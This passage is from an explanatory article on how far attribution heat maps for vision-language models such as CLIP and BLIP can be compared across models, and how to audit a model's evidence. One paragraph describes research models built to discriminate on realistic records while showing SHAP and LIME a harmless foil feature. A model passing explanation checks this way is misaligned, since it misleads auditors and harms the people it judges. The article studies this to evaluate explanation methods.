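Much smaller differences in score can change a map. If two models' scores never differ by more than $\epsilon$, the gap between the score with the dog hidden and the score with the frisbee hidden can differ by at most $2\epsilon$ between the models. In the four-patch example from the first section, those scores were 0.21 and 0.18, a gap of 0.03. A model whose scores were always within 0.01 of these would also rank the frisbee above the dog, but one whose scores differed by 0.02 might not. Gradient maps don't have this guarantee, because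 a small, rapid fluctuation in the score can change its slope a lot while barely changing its value.

Moeller and colleagues' comparison also included OpenAI's CLIP and a LAION-trained copy, which differed widely in how much attribution fell inside the named object's box. The two studies used different versions of the models and different photographs, but together they suggest that two models' representations can be close to rotations of each other even when their maps differ noticeably.

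Gupta and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect similar scores. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best score under the contrastive loss, after multiplication by the learned scale factor, is

$$s^*(I,T)=\log\frac{p(I,T)}{p(I)\,p(T)}+C$$

which measures how much more often an image and a text occur together than they would by chance. Suppose two web collections filter their images and their texts independently, for example by removing blurred pictures whatever their captions. The ratio is then the same in both collections, apart from a constant, and perfectly trained models would have pixel gradients that are equal up to scale.

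BLIP's training data don't fit that assumption, because its filter checked each caption against its image. CLIP-like models also can't reach the ideal score exactly, because cosine similarity has a limited range and the vectors have a limited number of dimensions. The theorem covers only images that could occur in the underlying data, which may exclude a fish on a grey canvas.

### Methods the argument covers

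The rotation argument covers mapping methods that depend only on a model's inputs and outputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, named this property implementation invariance: if two networks give equal outputs for all inputs, their attributions must be identical. Pixel gradients have it, and so do the integrated gradients that the paper introduced. This method starts from a baseline image $x'$, usually black, and averages the gradient along a straight line to the real image $x$:

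$$(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, and SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature to different combinations of the others. Occlusion and FIxLIP also qualify, because they record only scores for masked inputs.

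Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, can give different maps for networks that produce the same outputs. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) shows this by adding neurons to a VGG19 classifier whose contributions cancel out in the next layer. The classifier's outputs stay the same, but one common version of LRP, which follows only positive contributions, now assigns nearly all the attribution to parts of the image that have no connection to the output.

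Grad-CAM, Grad-ECLIP and M2IB all use vectors from inside the network, so the argument doesn't always apply to them. They would give the same maps if model B were model A with a rotation added at the end. But two networks could compute the same final vectors in different ways, and then the maps could differ. The tench maps came from Grad-ECLIP, so those maps alone don't rule out that CLIP's and BLIP's vectors are rotations of each other.

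Two models can have similar representations but different attention weights, because different weights can produce the same output. Suppose three patches have the values 1, 2 and 3. Attention weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give a weighted average of 2, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The attention map would be lowest on the middle patch for the first set and highest there for the second, but the rest of the network would receive the same number.

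Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this is possible in general when an attention head mixes more tokens than its value vectors have components. Let the rows of $V$ be the value vectors and $a$ the row of attention weights. If $\tilde a$ is a change in the weights that adds up to zero and satisfies $\tilde aV=0$, then

$$(a+\tilde a)V=aV$$

A small enough $\tilde a$ also keeps every weight positive. CLIP's ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens (196 patches and the class token) and 64 components per head, which leaves at least $197-64-1=132$ independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the head's output. A network may not be able to produce all of these alternative weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the weights are computed from queries and keys, so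 the number of components in each key vector limits which weights can occur.

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed a trained model's attention maps. In OpenCLIP, a few patches, often in plain background, develop very large vectors and attract much of the class token's attention, so they appear as bright spots on the map. The team traced these patches to fewer than ten neurons in one layer. Editing such neurons' activations let them move the bright spots to any position, including into a heart shape. When they moved the spots to an extra token outside the image, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 71.3 percent for one model size and 76.4 percent for another. The bright spots clearly weren't marking places where the model needed to find the object, although equal accuracy doesn't prove that every score stayed the same.

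Equal probabilities aren't enough for the rotation argument either. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that a classifier's gradients can change freely while its probabilities stay the same. If a model adds some amount $g(I)$ to the scores of all captions for an image, the softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{e^{s_j+g(I)}}{\sum_k e^{s_k+g(I)}}=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

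But the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of $g$, so two models could always give the same probabilities for a list of captions and still have different maps of the raw score.

### Same image vectors, different text vectors

Three invented pairs of models that aren't exact rotations of each other show how two models' representations can be more or less similar than their maps. Each model scores a photograph of a brown dog with a white frisbee against a caption that mentions both. A cue counts as 1 when it is visible and 0 when it is hidden, and the score is a dot product of vectors that aren't scaled to length one.

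| Pair | Model | Whole photograph | Dog hidden | Frisbee hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different text vectors | Dog 0.8, frisbee 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Different text vectors | Dog 0.2, frisbee 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Different objects encoded | Dog only | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Different objects encoded | Frisbee only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Different cues on the dog | Colour of the dog | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
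| Different cues on the dog | Shape of the dog | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The first pair of models has identical image encodings, so their image encoders are perfectly similar by any measure, such as CKA. The models differ only in their text vectors, which weight the dog and the frisbee differently. Both models give the whole photograph a score of 1, but one model's map peaks on the dog and the other's on the frisbee.

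Something similar can happen in CLIP because, as *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) describes, its text vectors act as the weights of a linear classifier applied to the image vector. This would be enough to explain the real frisbee maps, where BLIP's map gave more weight to the dog and CLIP's map gave more to the frisbee. The maps are therefore consistent with CLIP and BLIP having the same image encoding, but they don't show that they do.

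Researchers would have to compare scores as well as image vectors to detect the difference. Gupta and colleagues compared tables of image-text scores across several CLIP models and found them very similar. But in the invented example, the different weights would show up in such a table only if some photographs showed a dog without a frisbee or a frisbee without a dog.

### Cues that always occur together

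In the second pair, one model encodes only the dog and the other only the frisbee. If every photograph in a test set shows either both or neither, the two models give every photograph the same score, and their similarity is perfect. If the dog is then hidden in a photograph that shows both, the first model's score falls to 0 while the second's stays at 1.

Suppose the set has two photographs with both a dog and a frisbee and two with neither, so CKA is 1. Adding one photograph of a dog alone and one of a frisbee alone lowers CKA to 0.11, even though the models haven't changed. If all four combinations are equally common, CKA is 0.

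Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues produced this effect in image classifiers in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022). They trained one VGG-16 network on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and another on copies with a single added pixel whose position indicated the class. The second network classified pictures perfectly with the pixel and at about chance without it. They then correlated the two networks' lists of distances between pictures. The correlation was nearly as high as between two normally trained networks when the pixel was present, but low when it was absent.

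The high correlation depended on where the researchers placed the pixels, not only on the two cues occurring together. They had placed them so that classes far apart for the normal network also had pixels far apart. When they placed the pixels differently, the second network still relied on them completely, but the correlation was much lower. Such an arrangement is unlikely in ordinary photographs, but Dujmović and colleagues argue that natural categories can have a similar effect, because cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles a ship.

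Model stitching can hide the same difference. In this method, researchers connect the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a small trained layer, and measure how well the combination performs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) discusses earlier work in which stitching succeeded for networks trained to use different visual cues. This could happen with the invented models, because a connecting layer that passes on the dog signal as if it were the frisbee signal gives the right answer whenever both are present.

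Their remedy is to train the connecting layer on artificial images. A program starts from random noise and adjusts it until the first network represents it almost exactly as it does a real photograph. For the dog-only model, such an image would contain the dog cue but perhaps no frisbee, so the frisbee-only model would respond differently to it than to the photograph. On small image classifiers, this method revealed differences that ordinary stitching had missed. For instance, networks trained to withstand deliberately misleading changes to an image were less similar to ordinary networks than earlier studies had suggested.

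### Same region, different cue

The third pair has matching maps. One model recognises the dog by its brown colour and the other by its shape, so hiding the dog lowers both scores to 0, and hiding the frisbee affects neither. A very detailed gradient map might distinguish the models, with high values across the fur for one and along the outline for the other. A map with 14 by 14 patches would probably mark the dog for both.

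Yet the two models could organise photographs in completely different ways. For example, given separate photographs of a brown dog, a white dog, a brown sofa and a white frisbee, the colour model groups the brown dog with the sofa, while the shape model groups it with the white dog, and the CKA between the models is 0. Painting the brown dog white would lower only the colour model's score, which would show which model uses which cue.

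A similarity score can also miss this difference. Dujmović and colleagues imagine one system that encodes objects' shininess and another that encodes their overall shape. Shiny balloons and light bulbs are alike in both respects and differ from dogs in both, so the two systems would appear similar on a set of such objects. If their maps also marked the same objects, neither the score nor the maps would reveal that the systems use different cues.

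### Relations between images and changes within one image

The invented pairs show that similar representations don't guarantee similar maps, and that similar maps don't guarantee similar representations. The reason is that the two comparisons measure different things. CKA, like the measure that Huh and colleagues used for their Platonic hypothesis, compares relations between whole photographs, such as the dot product $F_i\cdot F_j$. A gradient map for photograph $I$ and caption $T$ is instead made of

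$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial I_p}=F_T\cdot\frac{\partial F_I}{\partial I_p}$$

where both vectors have length one. The text vector $F_T$ doesn't appear in the comparison between photographs, so it can differ as in the first invented pair. Nor does the derivative of $F_I$, which describes how the image vector would change if the photograph were slightly different.

Researchers can narrow the gap between similarity in representations and similarity in maps by including altered photographs in the comparison. If two models had perfect CKA over every possible image, including every masked or slightly changed copy, their image vectors would differ only by a rotation, a change of scale and a constant shift. Their derivatives would then differ only by rotation and scale, so apart from scale, only the text vectors could make their gradient maps differ. No one can test every image, but adding masked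 copies to an ordinary set would at least reveal when two models encode different objects.

Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, compared the derivatives themselves. For a small change $\varepsilon$ to an image, they measured a network's sensitivity as $\lVert J\varepsilon\rVert$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of its internal vector with respect to every pixel. They then searched for the pair of changes that best separated a set of networks. They compared two convolutional image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on 100 photographs. AlexNet was consistently more sensitive to changes in textured regions, which often belonged to the main object, and ResNet-50 to changes in smooth regions. The pattern also appeared when each network was trained from three different random starts.

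Training both networks on pictures with altered textures, a common way to make classifiers rely more on shape, left this pattern mostly unchanged. Training them to withstand misleading changes had a stronger effect, and the differences between networks then depended more on their training than on their design. The search selected for changes that separate the networks, so the results show that such differences exist but not how large they are for a typical change. The results also concern the whole internal vector, while a map of one score depends only on the part of the change that affects the match with the caption.

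Equal sensitivity to small changes doesn't guarantee a similar overall arrangement of responses, either. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) gives examples in which a set of responses lies along a curve. In these examples, bending the curve without stretching it keeps the distance between neighbouring points the same but brings distant points closer together. Two models could likewise respond equally strongly to every small change in a photograph and still differ in which photographs they represent as similar.

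In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) come closest to directly testing whether similarity scores predict attributions. They trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits, 20 with the usual loss and 20 with an extra loss that pushed individual hidden units to specialise in one digit. The extra loss left accuracy at about 98.5 percent.

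| Measure | Usual loss | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| CKA with the usual networks | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Correlation of distances with the usual networks | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Spread of attribution over hidden units (entropy) | 5.919 | 5.756 |
| Overlap of attribution | 0.463 | 0.407 |
| Accuracy on strongly blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

Neither similarity measure changed significantly, but the attributions and the accuracy on blurred digits did. Attribution entropy fell consistently across networks, but only by about 3 percent.

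These attributions describe hidden units, not pixels. If the hidden layer rotates and the next layer reverses the rotation, the attribution moves to different units while every pixel gradient stays the same. The experiment therefore shows that similarity scores can miss a change in how a network uses its units, but it doesn't show that they can miss a change in its heat maps. A direct test would measure image-vector similarity and map agreement for many pairs of vision-language models, and check whether pairs with more similar image vectors also have more similar maps.

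## What one model's map can and cannot tell

Most people who consult an attribution map have only one, made from one model and one photograph. If CLIP's map of the tench highlights the body, they might conclude that CLIP used the body to match the photograph to the name, that the body is what identifies a tench, or that BLIP would use the body too. The first claim is about CLIP, the second about tench and the third about BLIP, so each needs its own evidence.

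### What each claim needs

To show that CLIP used the body, a researcher has to change the body and check whether CLIP's score changes more than it does after an equally large change elsewhere in the image. The map alone can't show this. As the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains, most mapping methods, including all those based on gradients, compute associations relative to chosen reference inputs. Those associations are causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

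Even a confirmed location leaves open what the model does there. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients. In a complete method, the values add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and for a baseline. In a linear one, the map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps. Take two models that depend only on the brightness $x$ of one patch, with a baseline of 0 and a real value of 1:

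$$f(x)=x,\qquad g(x)=3x-2x^2$$

Both outputs rise from 0 to 1, so any complete method gives the patch a value of 1 in both models. But at $x=1$ the slope is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, so making the patch slightly brighter raises the output of $f$ and lowers that of $g$.

Whether the body identifies a tench is a question about photographs of fish, separate from whether a model uses the body. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes these questions using Shapley values, which SHAP estimates. A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over combinations of other features. To calculate it, researchers can fill in the hidden features independently of the visible ones, or with values that usually occur alongside the visible ones.

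Suppose half the photographs in a set show a tench, always with fins and body, and the other half show neither. A model outputs 1 if it detects a body and 0 otherwise, so its average output is 0.5. For a photograph of a tench, filling in hidden parts independently of the visible ones gives the body 0.5 of the credit and the fins 0, which is true to the model. Filling in what usually appears with the visible parts gives each 0.25, because fins always appear with a body. That result is true to the data, although the model does not use fins. Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the application.

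To show that a tench can be identified by its body, researchers would need photographs of many tench and similar fish, and a test of whether people or newly trained classifiers can distinguish them by the body alone. They would need to test BLIP itself to show that it uses the body.

### Choosing between models with the same answers

People also use explanations to choose between models in a Rashomon set, a group of models that perform about equally well. The explanations should differ when the models work differently. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, call this principle model relativism. They examined whether common ways of scoring explanations satisfy it, using tabular data about people rather than images.

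Some scores compare an explanation with a supposedly ideal one. For a model that adds up two features with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the ideal explanation is usually the weights themselves. But a score that uses only the features' order and signs would be the same for a model with weights of 0.5 and 0.3. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in an earlier, longer version of *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that weights of 0.99 and 0.01 are treated the same as 0.99 and 0.98. Comparing a heat map with an object's outline has a similar flaw, because the outline is the same for every model.

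The 2026 study's main experiment used models that someone had a motive to disguise. Each model based its decisions only on a protected feature, such as race or gender, when records were realistic, but switched to a harmless "foil" feature when they were not. SHAP and a similar method, LIME, build their explanations from altered records, many of them unrealistic, so they can report the foil as the most important feature and make a model that discriminates by race look like one that doesn't.

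The team built ten such cases from three datasets on lending and criminal justice. They wrote the competing explanations by hand and checked whether three scores were better for the correct explanation, which ranked the protected feature first, than for those that ranked a foil first.

| Score | What it measures | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| PGI | Change in output after altering features ranked important | 3 of 10 |
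| PGU | Change in output after altering features ranked unimportant | 7 of 10 |
| AXE | How well features ranked important predict the model's output on real records | 0 of 10 |

AXE, the team's own method, takes a record and finds the real records closest to it on the top-ranked feature alone. It then predicts the model's output for that record from the model's outputs for those neighbours. The predictions were correct for 95.5 to 100 percent of records when AXE used the protected feature, and for 68 to 77 percent when it used a foil.

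PGI and PGU are related to the deletion test for heat maps, so a misleading map could pass a deletion test if the model behaves differently on masked images. AXE doesn't alter inputs, but it can't distinguish a feature that the model uses from one that always accompanies it. In the tench example, fins predict the model's output perfectly, so AXE would give a perfect score to an explanation that names them. AXE would also need to be adapted for photographs, where the same pixel can show a fin in one picture and water in the next. Because the models were built to deceive, the failure counts don't show how often explanations mislead people about ordinary models.

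### Ordinary models of driving scenes

In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) studied models that nobody had manipulated. The models predicted a car's actions in 2,131 real driving scenes, and the researchers used them to identify the object that had caused each action. The models received descriptions of the objects' distances, movements and relative positions instead of pixels. One group had 100 models made of decision trees, whose performance differed by at most 2 percent. The other had 32 graph neural networks, which the team selected from 116 because they performed within 5 percent of the best.

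For each scene, every model's attributions ranked 42 or 45 features. The team measured agreement with Kendall's $W$. For $m$ models and $n$ features,

$$W=\frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

where $S$ adds up the squared differences between each feature's total rank and the average total. $W$ is 1 if all models give the same ranking. Unrelated rankings give $1/m$ on average, and $(mW-1)/(m-1)$ converts $W$ into the average rank correlation between two models, which the third column adds.

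| Models | $W$, all predictions | Average correlation between two models | $W$, correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Graph networks | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

Two graph networks of similar quality therefore ranked the features almost independently. The figures for correct predictions are harder to interpret, because the number of models that were right probably varied between scenes. Unrelated rankings from two models give a $W$ of 0.5 on average, and a single model always gives a $W$ of 1, which may explain the perfect agreement in some scenes.

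Spieker and colleagues were reassured that the models agreed better on the few most influential features, with a kappa of 0.6 to 0.9, but this agreement may be no better than chance. Their version of kappa appears to assume that two models agree by chance half the time on whether a feature is important. If so, models that each picked one of 42 features at random would reach a kappa of 0.91, and models that each picked five would reach 0.58.

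Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, since a pedestrian on a crossing and a ball rolling into the street are both good reasons to stop. The team couldn't separate such cases from accidental patterns in the training data. They recommend asking what reasons a good model could have for a prediction, instead of why one model made it. That question suits research on driving, but after an accident, investigators need to know what the model in the car depended on.

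### Agreement with people

Researchers often check a map by comparing it with where people look. Shen (2025) did this in *GLIMPSE* for Qwen2.5-VL, a generative vision-language model with 32 billion parameters, using maps of people's attention for the same questions. The paper's mapping method, also called GLIMPSE, combines attention weights and gradients across all layers and all words of an answer. Its maps had a rank correlation of 0.25 with people's, compared with 0.17 for the next best of six methods.

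When the question was what type of court a photograph of a tennis match showed, people looked at the player, but the model's map highlighted the surface and the court lines. The model correctly answered that it was a clay court. When the question was whether people in a boat were going forward or backward, people looked at the boat, but the map highlighted the oars and the splash. The model was right again. Both maps would have failed a test based on agreement with people, although court lines are better evidence of the type of court than a player is. Shen doesn't report hiding the lines or the player in the tennis photograph, so the map makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that the answer came from the lines.

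When the model is wrong, an odd map can also be more useful than a sensible-looking one. Asked which sex used a restroom, the model answered that both did, and its map highlighted the sinks instead of the urinals. If the map is accurate, it explains the mistake, whereas a map centred on the urinals would have looked more sensible without explaining it. Likewise, a method that outlined the most prominent object in every picture would agree well with people, but it would highlight the tennis player even if the model had used only the lines.

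Still, agreement with people is somewhat informative on average. Shen included people's own maps in the deletion and insertion tests. The table gives the results for the top 30 percent of patches.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| People's attention | 0.589 | 0.502 |

Maps made without any access to the model predicted its behaviour better than all six methods did. The model evidently depends mostly on regions that people also use, and even the best method misses some of them. In any single photograph, though, the model could depend on a region that people don't use, such as the tennis court.

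### Averaging maps and reporting their spread

If single maps are unreliable, one remedy is to average the maps of many models. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on models that perform equally well and finds that many of the papers that combine models do so to get more stable explanations.

The best evidence on images comes from Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*. They drew maps for photographs of birds with 85 image classifiers, rescaled each map and averaged the results. For one of their two mapping methods, the average for pixel $k$ was

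$$c_k=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{L_{ik}-\min L_i}{\max L_i-\min L_i}$$

where $L_i$ is the map of model $i$. The average matched the birds' outlines better than the map of any single classifier. Some of this improvement would occur even if all the classifiers used the same pixels, because averaging removes random noise. The result supports a claim about where the bird is. It says less about what identifies the species, since an outline includes the parts that all birds share.

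The main objection to averaging maps is that the average may not describe any actual model. If half the models use only the dog and half use only the frisbee, the average gives each object 0.5, even though no model uses both equally. Reporting the standard deviation helps, because it is 0.5 here but would be 0 if every model used both equally. Apicella and colleagues recommend publishing any averaged map with either the standard deviation or how often each feature is among a model's highest-ranked.

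*Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) applies the same idea to tabular data, plotting a feature's average effect on the prediction with an interval around it. In an example on building energy efficiency, 90 percent of the best model's curve lay inside the interval, so that model was typical of the set. But if the interval for the dog ran from 0 to 1, a reader could still take 0.5 as a reasonable middle value. When models fall into distinct groups, a separate average for each group is more informative.

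*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes a stricter method, by Laberge and colleagues, that keeps a statement such as "the dog matters more than the frisbee" only if it holds for every model within a set tolerance. Much of an averaged ranking fails this test. In the example, the method would not rank the dog and the frisbee at all, which is accurate but not very helpful.

Another objection to consensus is that it's just one more explanation, as fallible as the rest. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) argues that if the individual explanations are good and independent, the consensus is wrong on fewer inputs as their number grows. That independence is hard to achieve with models that learned from the same data. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), a paper on detecting poultry disease from sound, warns that a constant background artefact can produce high agreement between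 models and so look like a robust finding. Tench photographs could have the same problem if most of them showed the fish in someone's hands.

The disagreement between maps doesn't need to be resolved if each map is meant only for its own model. Different maps for CLIP and BLIP then don't contradict each other, and model relativism even requires them to differ if the models work differently. For someone who wants to know what CLIP used, averaging its map with others would only blur it. But this defence covers only maps that are faithful to their own model. It also no longer holds once the developer retrains the model, since a new random start alone can change the map. A map in a safety file should therefore state the exact version of the model it describes.

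### Checking an explanation on a second model

Instead of averaging, a researcher can check whether a second model depends on the same evidence. Using a second model is also tempting when the model of interest is closed or expensive to run. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) explains expensive language models using cheaper ones that have passed a screening test. This cuts the cost of explaining GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, by up to 88 percent.

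Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how well such explanations transfer between 11 language models. In the main test, the models answered 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. The team removed one sentence $i$ at a time from the input $x$ and recorded how far the model's preference for "yes" moved:

$$\Delta\ell_i=\ell(x)-\ell(x\text{ without }i),\qquad \ell=\log P(\text{yes})-\log P(\text{no})$$

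They then calculated $r^2$, the share of variation in one model's values explained by a straight-line fit to another model's values. The median over pairs of models was 0.718 for the preferences themselves but 0.451 for the effects of removing sentences. Shuffled effects gave 0.175 and repeated measurements gave at least 0.913, so the typical pair was at most 37 percent of the way from chance to the agreement between repeated measurements.

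Part of the gap between 0.718 for preferences and 0.451 for effects exists because capable models tend to answer correctly. When the correct answer was "yes" and both models gave it, the order reversed, with 0.214 for preferences and 0.559 for effects. Attention weights were a poor substitute for the test. They were very similar across the open models (a median of 0.904), yet one model's attention accounted for only 0.2 percent of the variation in another's effects.

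The transfer worked much better for some questions than for others. The team used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, to predict which sentence most influenced GPT-4o. In the third of cases where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the prediction was right 82 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for counting shared words. In the remaining cases it was right 47 percent of the time. Choosing cases by Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help. These are text models, so the percentages may not carry over to images, but the same test would work on any vision-language model that reports probabilities.

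### An audit with CLIP's map

Suppose a hospital uses a closed vision-language model to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The emergency department prints a marker in the corner of its images, and its patients have collapsed lungs more often than others do, so an auditor suspects that the model relies on the marker. She can't inspect the model's internals, so she uses CLIP to make a Grad-ECLIP map for an X-ray and the words "collapsed lung". The map highlights the lung, and she approves the hospital's model.

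At best, her map shows that CLIP used the lung. *ExplainerPFN* (2026), which estimates feature importance without querying the model, states that such an explanation can be faithful only to the data. Even a closely related model would have been a doubtful substitute, since Zhao and colleagues got different maps for the same X-ray from the original CLIP and a fine-tuned copy.

The auditor could have tested the hospital's model directly, since she can send it altered images. The invented results below show how often each model changed its answer on 200 X-rays after she painted over one region.

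| Region painted over | CLIP | Hospital's model |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed part of the lung | 70% | 25% |
| Printed marker | 2% | 40% |
| Random region of the same size | 3% | 4% |

The hospital's model uses the lung, but it depends more often on the marker, which CLIP practically ignores. CLIP's map would have been a fair guide to the hospital's model if that model had relied on the marker as little as CLIP does, but the auditor would have had to test the hospital's model to know that.

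CLIP's map could still help her decide which regions to paint over first. Other uses of borrowed maps don't require the two models to agree. *Attention Prompting on Image for Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) marks up images with CLIP's heat maps before other models answer questions about them, and the method works if their answers improve.

An audit is different because the company that sells the model has an interest in the result. Ganesh and colleagues warn of "regulatory-washing", in which a developer searches through equally accurate models for one that satisfies the auditor's measure. A vendor who may choose the stand-in could similarly try open models until one produces a map that highlights the lung. The auditor should therefore choose the regions and test images herself, and run the test on the version the hospital uses.
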